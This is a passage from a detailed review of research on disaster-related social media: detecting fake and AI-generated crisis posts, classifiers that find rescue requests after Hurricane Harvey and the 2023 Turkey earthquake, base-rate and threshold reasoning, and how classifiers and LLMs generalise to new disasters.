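The high accuracy did not carry over to another event. Boston was a hard test because its "fakes" were often genuine photographs of innocent people, and someone accusing a stranger writes differently from someone sharing a picture of a shark. But an agency cannot know what kind of fake will spread in the next disaster. *Verifying Information with Multimedia Content on Twitter* (Boididou, Middleton and colleagues, 2017), published three years later, uses a stricter test that removes near-copies and holds out one whole event at a time.

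### Can readers spot what is false?

Some earlier research had suggested that Twitter users would expose false reports on their own. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, Marcelo Mendoza and his colleagues found that users questioned rumours more often than true news. Mendoza, Carlos Castillo and Barbara Poblete later built a classifier that separated credible news topics from those that were not, with precision and recall of 70 to 80 per cent.

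That work measured success by agreement with human judges, but people can judge tweets superficially. Gupta and colleagues summarise a survey of about 200 people by Meredith Morris and others, in which users relied on features they could see at a glance, such as an account's name and picture. People can also doubt true reports, as they did the announcement of deaths at the Pukkelpop festival.

One of the methods that Boididou and colleagues compared in 2017 gives little weight to the crowd. It searches for tweets in which people call a picture real or fake and looks for the source they cite, such as the BBC. It treats an unsourced claim that a picture is real as a warning sign. This is closer to how journalists work, but it works only if a trusted organisation has already checked the picture.

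### Posts and pictures made with AI

Many of the older fakes were real photographs with false captions. People shared an old picture of soldiers guarding the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier as a picture from Sandy. After the 2015 Nepal earthquake, a photograph of two children, taken in Vietnam about ten years earlier, circulated as a picture of Nepalese survivors. Journalists can expose such a picture by finding an earlier copy, but a newly generated image has none. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, an AI-generated picture of a crying girl holding a puppy in a boat spread widely in the United States. Forensic software often cannot help, because platforms resize and compress uploaded pictures, destroying many of the traces the software looks for.

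Text is no easier to check. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested whether software can recognise AI-written disaster posts. They took 3,000 human posts about nine disasters from CrisisBench, a collection that combines several older datasets, including CrisisLexT26. From each post they made three more versions:

| Version | How they made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Original post | "… victims of an earthquake has grown up to 319" |
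| Proofread | A language model corrected only the errors | "… has grown to 319" |
| AI, factual | A model wrote a new post from a list of the facts | "At least 319 people were killed by Mexico's earthquake, officials say" |
| AI, emotional | A model added feeling to the factual version | "A worrying development: At least 319 people …" |

The first two versions counted as human and the last two as AI. In this example the AI version credits "officials", whom the original never mentioned, and this might make a reader trust the post more.

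None of the ready-made detectors worked. Fourteen combinations of method and language model had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52, and a detector designed for social media scored 0.52, barely better than chance. Zhou and Zhan then used posts from other disasters to set thresholds meant to limit false flags to 5 per cent of human posts. Of the 14 combinations, the one that caught the most AI posts flagged 3.6 per cent of them and 5.5 per cent of the human posts, so it was more likely to flag a human post than an AI one.

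Retraining the social media detector's final layer on disaster posts raised its AUC to 0.82, but much of the improvement came from flaws in the dataset. The researchers' cleaning of the AI posts had left a stray retweet marker, "RT", in 11 per cent of them, while almost none of the human posts had one. A simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as this marker, hashtags and length, told original human posts from factual AI posts with an AUC of 0.78. The retrained detector scored 0.73 on the same task, and 0.59 after the researchers removed the clues and trained it again. In 7 per cent of the sets, the proofread human post and the factual AI post were identical, so no detector could have told them apart.

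The AI posts came from one small model and were meant to restate true facts, so the benchmark tests whether AI or a person wrote a post, not whether the post is true. In a disaster, a filter that rejected AI-written posts would block a real call for help that a resident had translated with AI, but it would let through a false one that a person had written without AI.

Zhou and Zhan warn that fabricated rescue requests with plausible addresses could look like a cluster of need on a map and draw boats away from real victims. They recommend checking claims against other evidence, such as an account's history, location data and images. Earlier systems treated many independent reports of an event as a sign that it was real, but one person with a language model can now write 50 different reports of the same collapsed bridge. If an agency responds by demanding more confirmation, it will be slowest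 to help places where few people can post. When only one report comes from such a place, calling someone nearby is a better check than waiting for more tweets.

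## Rescue requests after Hurricane Harvey and the 2023 earthquake in Turkey

A boat crew or digging team can do little with a rescue request that has no address. After Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017 and after the earthquakes in Turkey in February 2023, many people posted requests with addresses, and volunteers collected the posts because official channels could not keep up. Researchers then built classifiers to find such requests and reported F1 scores above 0.9. But their test sets, like those in de Jong's tests of Twitcident, contained a far higher share of relevant posts than a live stream does. On a live stream, the same classifiers could raise many more false alarms than correct ones.

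### Addresses on Twitter in Houston

Houston's 911 emergency line received 56,000 calls in 15 hours, according to *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021). People who couldn't get through posted their addresses on social media instead. Time reported that a woman with two children tweeted early on a Sunday morning that the water was "swallowing us up". The 911 dispatchers were not responding, so she shared her address with her 463 followers and asked for help on Facebook. A little over an hour later, she tweeted that the fire service had picked her up and thanked whichever follower had "connections".

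*Intelligent Agent for Hurricane Emergency Identification and Text Information Extraction* (2021) explains that volunteers read through social media for rescue requests because emergency agencies lacked the capacity. One group, which used the account @HarveyRescue, compiled addresses and told people to include the full address, the number of people, a phone number and any special needs in their requests, add #HarveySOS and mention the account. These instructions were easier to follow than Tweak the Tweet's codes, but more than half of the requests examined in *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* had no hashtag.

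Houston's police and other local services urged people not to tweet rescue requests, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Tweet analysis could pinpoint where to send emergency help*. Emergency services can automatically trace where a phone call came from and who made it, which they cannot do with a tweet, and a dispatcher can question the caller. The advice was sound for anyone who could reach a dispatcher, but it gave no alternative to people whose calls went unanswered.

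### The Turkish disaster map

On February 6, 2023, two earthquakes struck nine hours apart and killed at least 53,537 people in Turkey and 8,476 in Syria, according to Al-Emadi and colleagues. Some people under the rubble still had working phones. A man in Hatay tweeted that he was trapped with his mother and brother. Thousands of people retweeted him in less than an hour, and people living nearby got the family out, according to Middle East Eye's *Turkey earthquake*. Northeastern Global News' *How social media has become an important tool in helping disaster victims* (2023) reports that rescuers found a 20-year-old after he recorded a video for his WhatsApp contacts describing the building he was under. A program that reads tweets would have found the Hatay man's message but missed the WhatsApp video.

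Within hours of the earthquake, Turkish programmers gathered on the chat service Discord and began to build afetharita ("disaster map"), a public map of people who needed help. Gündoğmuş recounts in *How an Open-Source Disaster Map Helped Thousands of Earthquake Survivors* that it went online about a day and a half after the earthquake. A volunteer explains the software in *Using Machine Learning to Aid Survivors and Race through Time*, published on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models.

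Many survivors had posted screenshots of text, which a keyword search cannot read. One program turned these images into text, extracted names, phone numbers and addresses, and saved them in a database for the authorities. For tweets, the volunteers used a Turkish version of BERT, a language model that interprets each word using the words around it. They trained it to mark the words that formed an address. Another service converted the address into coordinates, and the request appeared as a point on the map.

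Another model sorted requests by need, such as shelter or food. Training it took about three minutes, so the volunteers could retrain it as they collected labels. They focused on avoiding missed requests, ranked their models by recall and F1, and chose a separate threshold for each category.

Hugging Face's *Deprem NER Training Results* gives the error rates of one of these models ("deprem" means earthquake). Across ten categories its precision was 0.77 and its recall 0.85, so it missed about one label in seven. Recall was 0.91 for the most common category and only 0.59 for the worst. The results list the categories by number instead of name, so readers cannot tell how well the model recognised calls for rescue. It is also unclear whether the map used this version.

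The map had 627,000 visitors. In the first three days, its volunteers heard that it had helped teams from AKUT, a Turkish search and rescue association, save 160 people. That figure comes from the project's own announcement, and some of those people might have been found without the map. False reports of collapsed buildings also hampered the search teams. Hugging Face's account attributes this to poor communications and transport.

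A separate team, Toraman, Kucukkaya and colleagues (2023), tested each step of a similar tool in *Tweets Under the Rubble*. They collected 1.8 million tweets from the first 12 hours after the earthquake and labelled 800 of them, plus 200 older tweets. Of these 1,000, 418 called for rescue or supplies. Their Turkish BERT classifier identified these calls with an F1 of 0.98. Extracting addresses was much harder (F1 of 0.71) than extracting cities (0.94).

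The team then ran the tool on 1,000 new tweets. It flagged 473, extracted details such as names or places from 423 and put 407 on the map. The trial did not measure how many of the 407 points were in the right place. A search team needs the right building, so the 0.71 is probably a better guide to the tool's usefulness than the 0.98.

On February 8, about two and a half days after the first earthquake, internet providers in Turkey restricted access to Twitter while people were still alive under the rubble. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet disruptions, detected the restriction on several networks. Access returned after about 12 hours, once officials had held talks with Twitter.

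No one knows how many rescues this delayed. A trapped person with a weak signal and a failing battery needed a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country, to post a plea. Volunteers in Turkey also needed one to look for new requests or check whether help had reached someone. Software abroad could still collect tweets, but it would have received fewer from the disaster area, and that drop could look like a fall in need on a map. A rescue map that depends on one platform should have a second source, such as the text messages that volunteers used in Haiti.

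### VictimFinder

In *VictimFinder*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2022) tried to automate the volunteers' search after Harvey. They retrieved 25 million tweets from August 25 to 31, 2017, that contained words such as "harvey", "flood", "houston" or "rescue". They kept original tweets in English that included a ZIP code (a US postcode) from coastal Texas. After they removed duplicates, 3,191 tweets remained.

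Two students labelled every tweet, using questions based on @HarveyRescue's advice. They found 1,935 tweets that asked for help and 2,003 that gave a full address. They also applied 1,278 labels for descriptions of the victims, such as their age or health, and 57 for descriptions of the hazard, such as the water level. A tweet could have several labels.

Zhou and colleagues compared ten classifiers. Each used a language model, already trained on a large body of text, to turn a tweet into numbers, and then learned from the labels which numbers indicated a request. The oldest model, GloVe, represents a word in the same way wherever it appears. ELMo and BERT also use the context, so they can represent "attic" differently in "trapped in the attic" and "attic insulation for sale". The researchers trained the classifiers on 80 per cent of the tweets, used 10 per cent for adjustments and tested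 them on the other 10 per cent, about 319 tweets. These are some of the results for requests for help:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses in the same proportions as the labels | 0.642 | 0.618 | 0.630 |
| GloVe | 0.782 | 0.850 | 0.831 |
| ELMo | 0.779 | 0.963 | 0.846 |
| DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | 0.881 | 0.903 | 0.905 |
| BERT with a convolutional neural network | 0.897 | 0.933 | 0.919 |

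(The F1 scores are as published and differ slightly from what the usual formula gives for the precision and recall shown.) BERT clearly improved on GloVe. The differences among the BERT versions are too small to matter in a test of this size, but DistilBERT ran in about half the time of the standard BERT classifier.

The random guesses score an F1 of 0.630 because 61 per cent of the tweets are requests for help. A program that flagged every tweet would score 0.755. The 1,935 known requests make up fewer than one in 12,000 of the original 25 million tweets. The true share must have been higher, since many people would have asked for help without giving a ZIP code, but even ten times as many requests would be only about one in 1,300.

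The test set would represent the task fairly if an agency ran VictimFinder only on tweets that had passed the ZIP code filter. But that filter left 3,191 tweets for a whole week, which one person could read in about eight hours at the nine seconds per tweet that AIDR's developers measured. The classifier would save far more work on the unfiltered stream, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it there.

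For *Machine-learning methods for identifying social media-based requests for urgent help during hurricanes*, Devaraj, Murthy and Dontula (2020) looked at random tweets from a collection of more than 2 million about Harvey and found almost no urgent requests for help. They therefore selected tweets with hashtags containing "help", "rescue" or "911", and labelled 2,474 of them. Only 7.6 per cent of these were urgent. Their neural network identified the urgent tweets with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.92.

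That recall does not include requests without such a hashtag. The team's original search also excluded tweets containing any of several common words, including "like", "new" and "show", so a plea that said "looks like the water is still rising" would not have reached the classifier.

Scores can be much lower on a random sample. The language model had an F1 of 0.51 for general requests for help on Al-Emadi and colleagues' random sample from the Turkish earthquake, about half of what Toraman and colleagues reported. The comparison is loose because the language model had no labelled examples to learn from and the two teams defined requests differently, but the random sample is closer to what a responder would face.

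### A million posts with 500 real requests

An invented example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose that a million posts arrive, 500 of them are real rescue requests, and a classifier has a recall of 92 per cent. It finds 460 of the requests. The number of false alerts depends on its *false alarm rate*, the share of the other 999,500 posts that it wrongly flags:

| False alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
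|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 460 | about 1,000 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 460 | about 100 | 82% |

The first row is realistic because Devaraj and colleagues' neural network had the same recall and a false alarm rate of about 1.4 per cent, estimated from its published scores. Its precision was still 0.84 because about one tweet in 13 in the test was urgent, compared with one in 2,000 in this example.

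The scores for the best version of VictimFinder imply a false alarm rate of about 16 per cent, or some 160,000 false alerts in a million posts. It would probably do better on a live stream, because the irrelevant tweets in its test all contained a Texas ZIP code and many must have resembled requests. But the test had only about 126 irrelevant tweets, too few to show how much better, since a single false alarm would amount to a rate of 0.8 per cent. Researchers would need tens of thousands of irrelevant posts from a real stream to tell a rate of 0.01 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent.

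### Where to set the threshold

A precision of 4 per cent sounds useless, but whether it is depends on what the errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that a post is a real request, C_fp the cost of a false alarm and C_fn the cost of a miss. Flagging the post is a mistake only if it is not a request, and ignoring it is a mistake only if it is:

expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × C_fp

expected cost of ignoring = p × C_fn

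Flagging is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

Adding p × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < p × (C_fp + C_fn), so the agency should flag the post when:

p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the usual default. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2 per cent. At that ratio, finding one more person justifies up to 500 false alarms. The classifier with a precision of 4 per cent raises about 22 false alarms for each real request, so its alerts are well worth reading.

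The choice of classifier can also depend on how much worse a missed request is than a false alarm. In VictimFinder's test, ELMo found about six more requests than the best BERT version and raised about 32 more false alarms. BERT has the higher F1, but ELMo is much better if a missed request is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest ELMo where missing fewer requests matters most. A lower threshold might let BERT match ELMo's recall with fewer false alarms, but the published scores cover only one threshold for each classifier.

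A ratio of 500 to 1 is plausible when a false alarm takes someone a minute to read. It is too high for deciding whether to send a boat, because a crew at the wrong address cannot help people elsewhere. If a wasted trip is a fifth as bad as leaving a real caller without help, the threshold for sending the boat is 1 ÷ 6, or 17 per cent. The agency therefore needs a low threshold for showing a post to a person and a higher one for acting on it. A phone call to the sender can settle many cases in between.

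The rule requires *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 2 per cent of the posts given a probability of 2 per cent are requests. Many classifiers rank posts sensibly but give them the wrong probabilities. AUC does not detect this because it depends only on the ranking.

VictimFinder's training data would cause a large error of this kind. A classifier that has learned from tweets of which 61 per cent ask for help will expect requests to be just as common in the live stream. The usual correction works with odds, the chance that a post is a request divided by the chance that it isn't:

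corrected odds = odds from the classifier × (odds in the live stream ÷ odds in the training data)

The labelled tweets included 1,935 requests and 1,256 others, so the odds in the training data are 1,935 ÷ 1,256, or about 1.54. In the million posts they are 500 ÷ 999,500, or about 0.0005. The correction therefore divides the classifier's odds by about 3,080:

| Probability from the classifier | Corrected probability |
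|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 86% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 3% |

The threshold of 0.2 per cent, which applies after the correction, corresponds to an uncorrected classifier score of 86 per cent. An operator who flagged everything with an uncorrected score above 0.2 per cent would probably have to read most of the stream.

This correction assumes that the proportion of requests may differ between training and use, but that requests and other posts each look the same in both. Posts without a ZIP code may well look different, so someone has to check the probabilities against labels from the current disaster. That takes a lot of labelling, because 2,000 posts with a true probability of 0.2 per cent would contain only about four requests.

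A language model that answers only yes or no gives no probability to correct, but Al-Emadi and colleagues could shift the balance between precision and recall by changing the model's instructions. Longer instructions raised the precision for help requests to 0.69 but halved the recall, which would make the results much worse if a missed request counted 500 times as much as a false alarm.

The rule also treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, so it ignores how false alarms delay the real requests behind them in the queue when too few people are available to check alerts. The classifier with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent produces 10,455 alerts in all. If each takes a minute to check, 20 people need nearly nine hours. If all the alerts were waiting when they started and they checked them in random order, a real request would wait more than four hours on average.

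A short-staffed team should therefore check the most probable requests first. If alerts arrive faster than the team can check them, it has to either raise the threshold and miss more real requests, or find more people.

### Copies, old requests and people already rescued

A classifier can correctly flag a post that no longer needs a response. In *Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, 1,667 requests with full addresses came from only 824 different places. If half of the 460 real alerts in the example were copies, they would cover only 230 places. If rescuers had already reached a third of these, about 153 would still need help, or 1.5 per cent of all alerts instead of 4 per cent.

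Software can group requests by address, which avoids repeated checks of the same place and may prevent two crews from going there. But it should keep the individual messages, because several families in a collapsed apartment building may post the same street number, and one message may give the floor or mention a child the others leave out.

Outdated requests are harder to recognise. The Houston woman's plea was still on Twitter after the fire service had picked her up. A classifier would have been correct to label it a request, and anyone who saw only a retweet could have sent a second crew. Devaraj and colleagues defined an urgent tweet as one about people who still needed help, and they criticised older categories for mixing such tweets with reports of completed rescues. But because their classifier read only the text of a tweet, it could learn that "we have been rescued" is not a request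 but could not tell whether someone who had written "please send help" was now safe.

A system used for rescue therefore has to follow each case after the first alert. It could search for later posts by the same person, record when someone last confirmed the request, and show whether a crew is on its way. The age of a request alone is a poor reason to close the case, because people can survive under rubble for days and their phones may have run out of power. Closing a case by mistake is as bad as missing the request, so a volunteer should speak to the person, or to the crew that reached them, before removing the address from the map.

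## Classifiers tested on new disasters, from word counts to large language models

VictimFinder's developers trained it on tweets about Hurricane Harvey and tested it on other tweets about the same hurricane. An agency needs a classifier that works in the next disaster, when the place names, hashtags and perhaps the language will be different. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the data a classifier is later used on *domain shift*. To measure it, they need tweets from many disasters, labelled with the same categories. Several groups have published such collections, and many of the scores for newer methods, including large language models (LLMs), come from tests on them.

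### The shared collections

| Collection | Disasters | Labelled tweets |
|---|---|---|
| CrisisLexT26 | 26, in 2012 and 2013 | about 28,000 |
| AIDR's 19-crisis corpus | 19, from 2013 to 2015 | about 50,000 |
| HumAID | 19, from 2016 to 2019 | 77,196 |
| TREC Incident Streams | 98 | 136,263 |

*What to Expect When the Unexpected Happens* (Olteanu, Vieweg and Castillo, 2015) introduced CrisisLexT26, a collection of tweets that paid workers sorted into categories such as affected people, infrastructure, donations and sympathy.

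For the 19-crisis corpus, Imran and colleagues collected 52 million tweets with AIDR, more than half of them about the 2014 conflict in Gaza. They took their nine categories from those used by OCHA. Volunteers labelled tweets during the disasters, and paid workers later labelled more for categories that had too few. A tweet received a category only when three people agreed on it.

The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier on eight of the disasters. For reports of deaths and injuries, the best AUC was at least 0.95 in every disaster. Reports of missing or trapped people were harder to classify. They made up about 6 per cent of the labelled tweets from the 2015 Nepal earthquake and the 2014 Pakistan floods, where the best AUCs were 0.89 and 0.85. In the other six disasters they made up at most 1.3 per cent, and the best AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

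HumAID is the collection that most of the recent LLM studies use. Alam, Qazi and colleagues (2021), in *HumAID*, started with tweets that AIDR had collected by keyword and reduced their number in several steps:

| Step | Tweets left |
|---|---|
| Collected by keyword | 24,859,155 |
| Posted during the disaster itself | 16,408,465 |
| From the affected area | 7,105,224 |
| In English | 6,890,056 |
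| Relevant according to an earlier classifier | 2,433,291 |
| At least three words long | 2,417,874 |
| Not a near-copy of another tweet | 337,082 |
| Sampled for labelling | 109,612 |

These steps saved the paid workers from reading millions of prayers and retweets, but they also made HumAID easier to classify than a live stream. The earlier classifier, a random forest with an F1 of 0.77, discarded 65 per cent of the tweets it received. Any call for help it missed is absent from HumAID, so newer classifiers are not tested on it. The language filter had the largest effect in Ecuador, where it removed 88 per cent of the tweets from the area of the 2016 earthquake. The team also sampled the categories more evenly than they occur, so precision on HumAID is a poor guide to precision in use.

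Alam and colleagues describe HumAID's labels as more consistent than those in older collections. But workers had to choose one category for each tweet, even when several applied. The categories also omit much of what responders need. *HUMAID-NER* (2026) notes that HumAID and similar collections label each tweet as a whole, without marking the places or people it mentions. A classifier could therefore score perfectly on "requests or urgent needs" without extracting any addresses.

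The Incident Streams evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference tried to capture urgency as well as topic, using a scale for how critical each message was. From 2018 to 2021, research groups ran their systems on the same tweets, and the organisers scored the results. The 2019 editions had 25 categories and 15 participating groups (McCreadie, Buntain and Soboroff, 2020, *Incident streams 2019*). *TREC Incident Streams* reports that more than 10 per cent of the 2018 tweets contained actionable information. That is far above the share of rescue requests in a typical stream, and it depends on how broadly the organisers defined "actionable". By the final year, the track had produced the largest collection in the table (Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, 2022, *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End*).

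### Random splits and held-out disasters

The easiest way to make a test set is to set aside a random fifth of the labelled tweets. If a collection covers five disasters, the classifier is then trained and tested on different tweets from the same five. Near-copies can end up in both the training and test sets, which is how duplicates raised the scores of AIDR and of the detector for fake Sandy pictures. Removing the copies solves only part of the problem, because a classifier trained on hundreds of Harvey tweets can also learn to associate the name of a particular Houston reservoir with flood damage. That helps it classify other Harvey tweets but not tweets about an earthquake in Nepal.

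A stricter test trains the classifier on some disasters and tests it on another. Imran, Mitra and Srivastava (2016), in *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages*, did this with five earthquakes and six floods. They kept 30 per cent of each disaster's labelled tweets as a fixed test set. They trained a random forest on earlier disasters of the same type, then added the other 70 per cent of the new disaster's labels and trained it again:

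| New disaster | Earlier disasters only: F1 | Earlier disasters only: AUC | With new labels: F1 | With new labels: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica earthquake | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Guatemala earthquake | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Bohol earthquake, Philippines | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Nepal earthquake | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Queensland floods | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
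| Alberta floods | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Manila floods | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Colorado floods | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Sardinia floods | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

On average, F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.84. In most cases this took about 600 new labels, or four and a half hours of combined work if three people label each tweet and spend nine seconds each on it. These results support AIDR's practice of collecting new labels for every disaster.

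The gap is probably somewhat larger than domain shift alone would produce. The researchers do not mention removing duplicates, and Alam and colleagues later found near-copies in CrisisLexT26, which supplied many of these tweets. Some of the new training tweets may therefore have been copies of test tweets. Inconsistent labelling may also have contributed to the very low score for Nepal. Volunteers probably labelled many of the Nepal tweets, while paid workers labelled most of the others, and the two groups may have understood the categories differently.

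### When another language helps and when it hurts

About 90 per cent of the tweets from the 2012 earthquake in Italy were in Italian. Imran and colleagues tested whether they were of any use for earthquakes elsewhere:

| Test tweets | Training tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | Costa Rica | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Guatemala | Costa Rica, Italy | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
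| Bohol | Costa Rica, Guatemala | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Bohol | Costa Rica, Guatemala, Italy | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Nepal | Costa Rica, Guatemala, Bohol | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Nepal | Costa Rica, Guatemala, Bohol, Italy | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The Italian tweets helped the classifier sort tweets from Guatemala, which were mostly in Spanish. The classifier compared words, and the two languages share many of them, such as "terremoto" ("earthquake"). Adding the Italian tweets also doubled the number of training tweets, so some of the gain may have come from quantity alone.

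The Italian tweets lowered the AUC for Bohol and Nepal, where the tweets were mainly in English. The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of benefit, because F1 for Bohol hardly changed and recall rose. When the researchers kept only the English tweets in the Italian collection, about a tenth of it, the AUC for Bohol recovered to 0.77.

More data from the same type of disaster could also hurt. A classifier trained on the floods in Queensland, Australia, had an F1 of 0.61 on the Alberta floods. Adding tweets in a mix of English and Tagalog from floods in the Philippines lowered its F1 to 0.40. But for the Manila floods, the Philippine tweets were a better training set (AUC of 0.91) than the Alberta tweets (0.77).

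Changing the type of disaster reduced performance more than changing the country. Even when both disasters were in the same country, a classifier trained on the Bohol earthquake scored an AUC of only 0.58 on Philippine floods, and one trained on the Sardinian floods scored 0.69 on the Italian earthquake. Older labels can still help with a new kind of crisis, however. *Incident Streams 2020* (Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, 2020) reported that tweets about COVID-19 had a different mix of topics and priorities from those about other crises, yet systems that used the older data still did better than the baselines.

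Imran and colleagues advise checking each old dataset against a small labelled sample from the new disaster and leaving out any that lower the score. This is sensible, but someone has to label tweets from the new disaster before the agency can tell which old datasets to use.

### From word counts to neural networks

The random forest in these tests, like EMERSE and AIDR, represented a tweet by the words and word pairs it contained, so a word that had not appeared in training was no help. *Word embeddings* reduced this problem by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. Imran and colleagues trained embeddings of 300 numbers per word on the 52 million tweets in the 19-crisis corpus. With these, a classifier that has learned from tweets about a "quake" can also handle one about a "tremor".

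Neural networks then learned to combine the embeddings of neighbouring words. They often beat the older classifiers, but Alam and colleagues cite one comparison in which a support vector machine did about as well. BERT and related models followed, and VictimFinder used them. Researchers pretrained BERTweet on tweets in general and CrisisTransformers on tweets about crises.

RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, was the best model in the original tests on HumAID, with a weighted F1 of 0.781, according to ROC-HCI's *HumAID*. Weighted F1 counts each category in proportion to its size. Many later studies use *macro-F1*, the plain average over the categories, so a rare category such as missing people counts as much as a common one. *HUMAID-NER* gives a macro-F1 of 0.70 to 0.75 for models of this kind.

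All of them still need labels for the task, but an LLM does not, so an agency could start using one in the first minutes of a disaster. LLMs can also work in many languages, as Mistral-NeMo did with Turkish tweets about the 2023 earthquake. HumAID is entirely in English, so scores on it don't measure how much accuracy drops in Tagalog or Haitian Creole.

### No examples, a few examples and fine-tuning

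Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on HumAID's ten main categories. They first gave it only instructions and the list of categories, then added five to ten labelled tweets as examples. Finally they *fine-tuned* it (trained it further on labelled tweets) using LoRA, a method that leaves the model's 8 billion parameters unchanged and trains additional ones, about 2 per cent of the total. The training ran on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

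| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 41.8% | 0.34 |
| Examples picked by hand | 32.7% | 0.35 |
| Random examples, the same for every tweet | 50.5% | 0.45 |
| The labelled tweets most similar to the new one | 64.1% | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning on 53,531 labelled tweets | 79.6% | 0.78 |

With instructions alone, this model found 68 per cent of the tweets that asked for help, but only about 10 per cent of the tweets it put in that category belonged there. Fine-tuning raised F1 for requests to 0.62, still far below the 0.93 for deaths and injuries.

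Choosing similar tweets as examples helped a lot before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it lowered accuracy by one to two points, because the similar tweets were often about the same type of disaster but belonged to a different category.

The results in the last two rows of the table would be hard to achieve on the first day of a disaster. HumAID's standard split puts tweets from the same 19 disasters in the training and test sets, and Han and colleagues did not reserve any disaster for testing. An agency facing a new storm would have to rely on labels from older ones. In their second task, the fine-tuned model named the type of disaster correctly in 98.8 per cent of tweets, but it may only have had to learn that Harvey and Irma were hurricanes.

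The fine-tuned LLM's weighted F1 was 0.793, barely above the 0.781 that the much smaller RoBERTa had reached in 2021. The labels may explain why the score has risen so little. The test tweet "Not water, not electricity. This earthquake has hit us horrible" is labeled "not humanitarian" in HumAID. The fine-tuned model chose "other relevant information", and GPT-4 chose infrastructure damage, which is surely what a relief agency would want. Another tweet, which says that people urgently need food and water and that the Red Cross is coming, is labeled "requests". Both models put it under rescue and donations, which is also reasonable.

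Han and colleagues gave 300 tweets from the ten most common kinds of error to GPT-4. It agreed with HumAID's label in only 22 per cent of them, and in 3 per cent when the choice was between "other relevant information" and "not humanitarian". They conclude that the categories overlap and that merging some of them would help more than a better model. Low agreement was to be expected, because the fine-tuned model had already disagreed with HumAID's label on all of these tweets. The tweet about water and electricity looks more like a labelling mistake than a borderline case. Whether the labels are mistaken or the categories overlap, a perfect score on HumAID would mean reproducing choices that an agency would not want.

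Some researchers remove tweets that are hard to categorise. *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2025) leaves out "other relevant information" as an outlier, although Han and colleagues count 16 per cent of HumAID's tweets in that category. Software used in a real disaster would still receive such tweets and have to classify them.

### Training a small model on an LLM's labels

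An LLM can also take over most of the labelling. In *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o (released in 2024) only instructions and tested it on ten HumAID disasters. Its macro-F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.68 for BERTweet trained on every available label from the same disasters. GPT-4o did well on deaths and injuries (0.89) and poorly on requests and urgent needs (0.53). The team also tried GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and neither did better. Later models may do better, but if many labels are doubtful, a better model will not necessarily score higher.

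The researchers then used GPT-4o's answers to train BERTweet. In the method that worked best with few labels, people label as few as five tweets per category and GPT-4o labels the rest of the training tweets. Two copies of BERTweet learn from both sets and repeatedly exchange their own labels, so that each can correct some of the other's mistakes. The table compares this method with BERTweet trained only on the human labels, and with *self-training*, in which a model labels more tweets itself and learns from those it is surest about. The scores are macro-F1:

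| Human labels per category | BERTweet alone | Self-training | With GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

With five labels per category, about 50 tweets in all, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.40 when the team replaced GPT-4o's labels with BERTweet's and left the rest of the method unchanged. With 50 labels per category, simple self-training does slightly better than the method with GPT-4o's labels and has no LLM fees.

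The methods relied on more human labels than the table suggests, because Ativo and colleagues tuned each method's settings, apparently on a separate set of 224 to 954 labelled tweets per disaster. Nobody would have those labels on the first day. The methods also did poorly on rare categories. The training tweets from Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, included only 13 about missing people, and the F1 for such categories was close to zero. An LLM can label more tweets, but this adds few examples if the collection contains hardly any reports of missing people.

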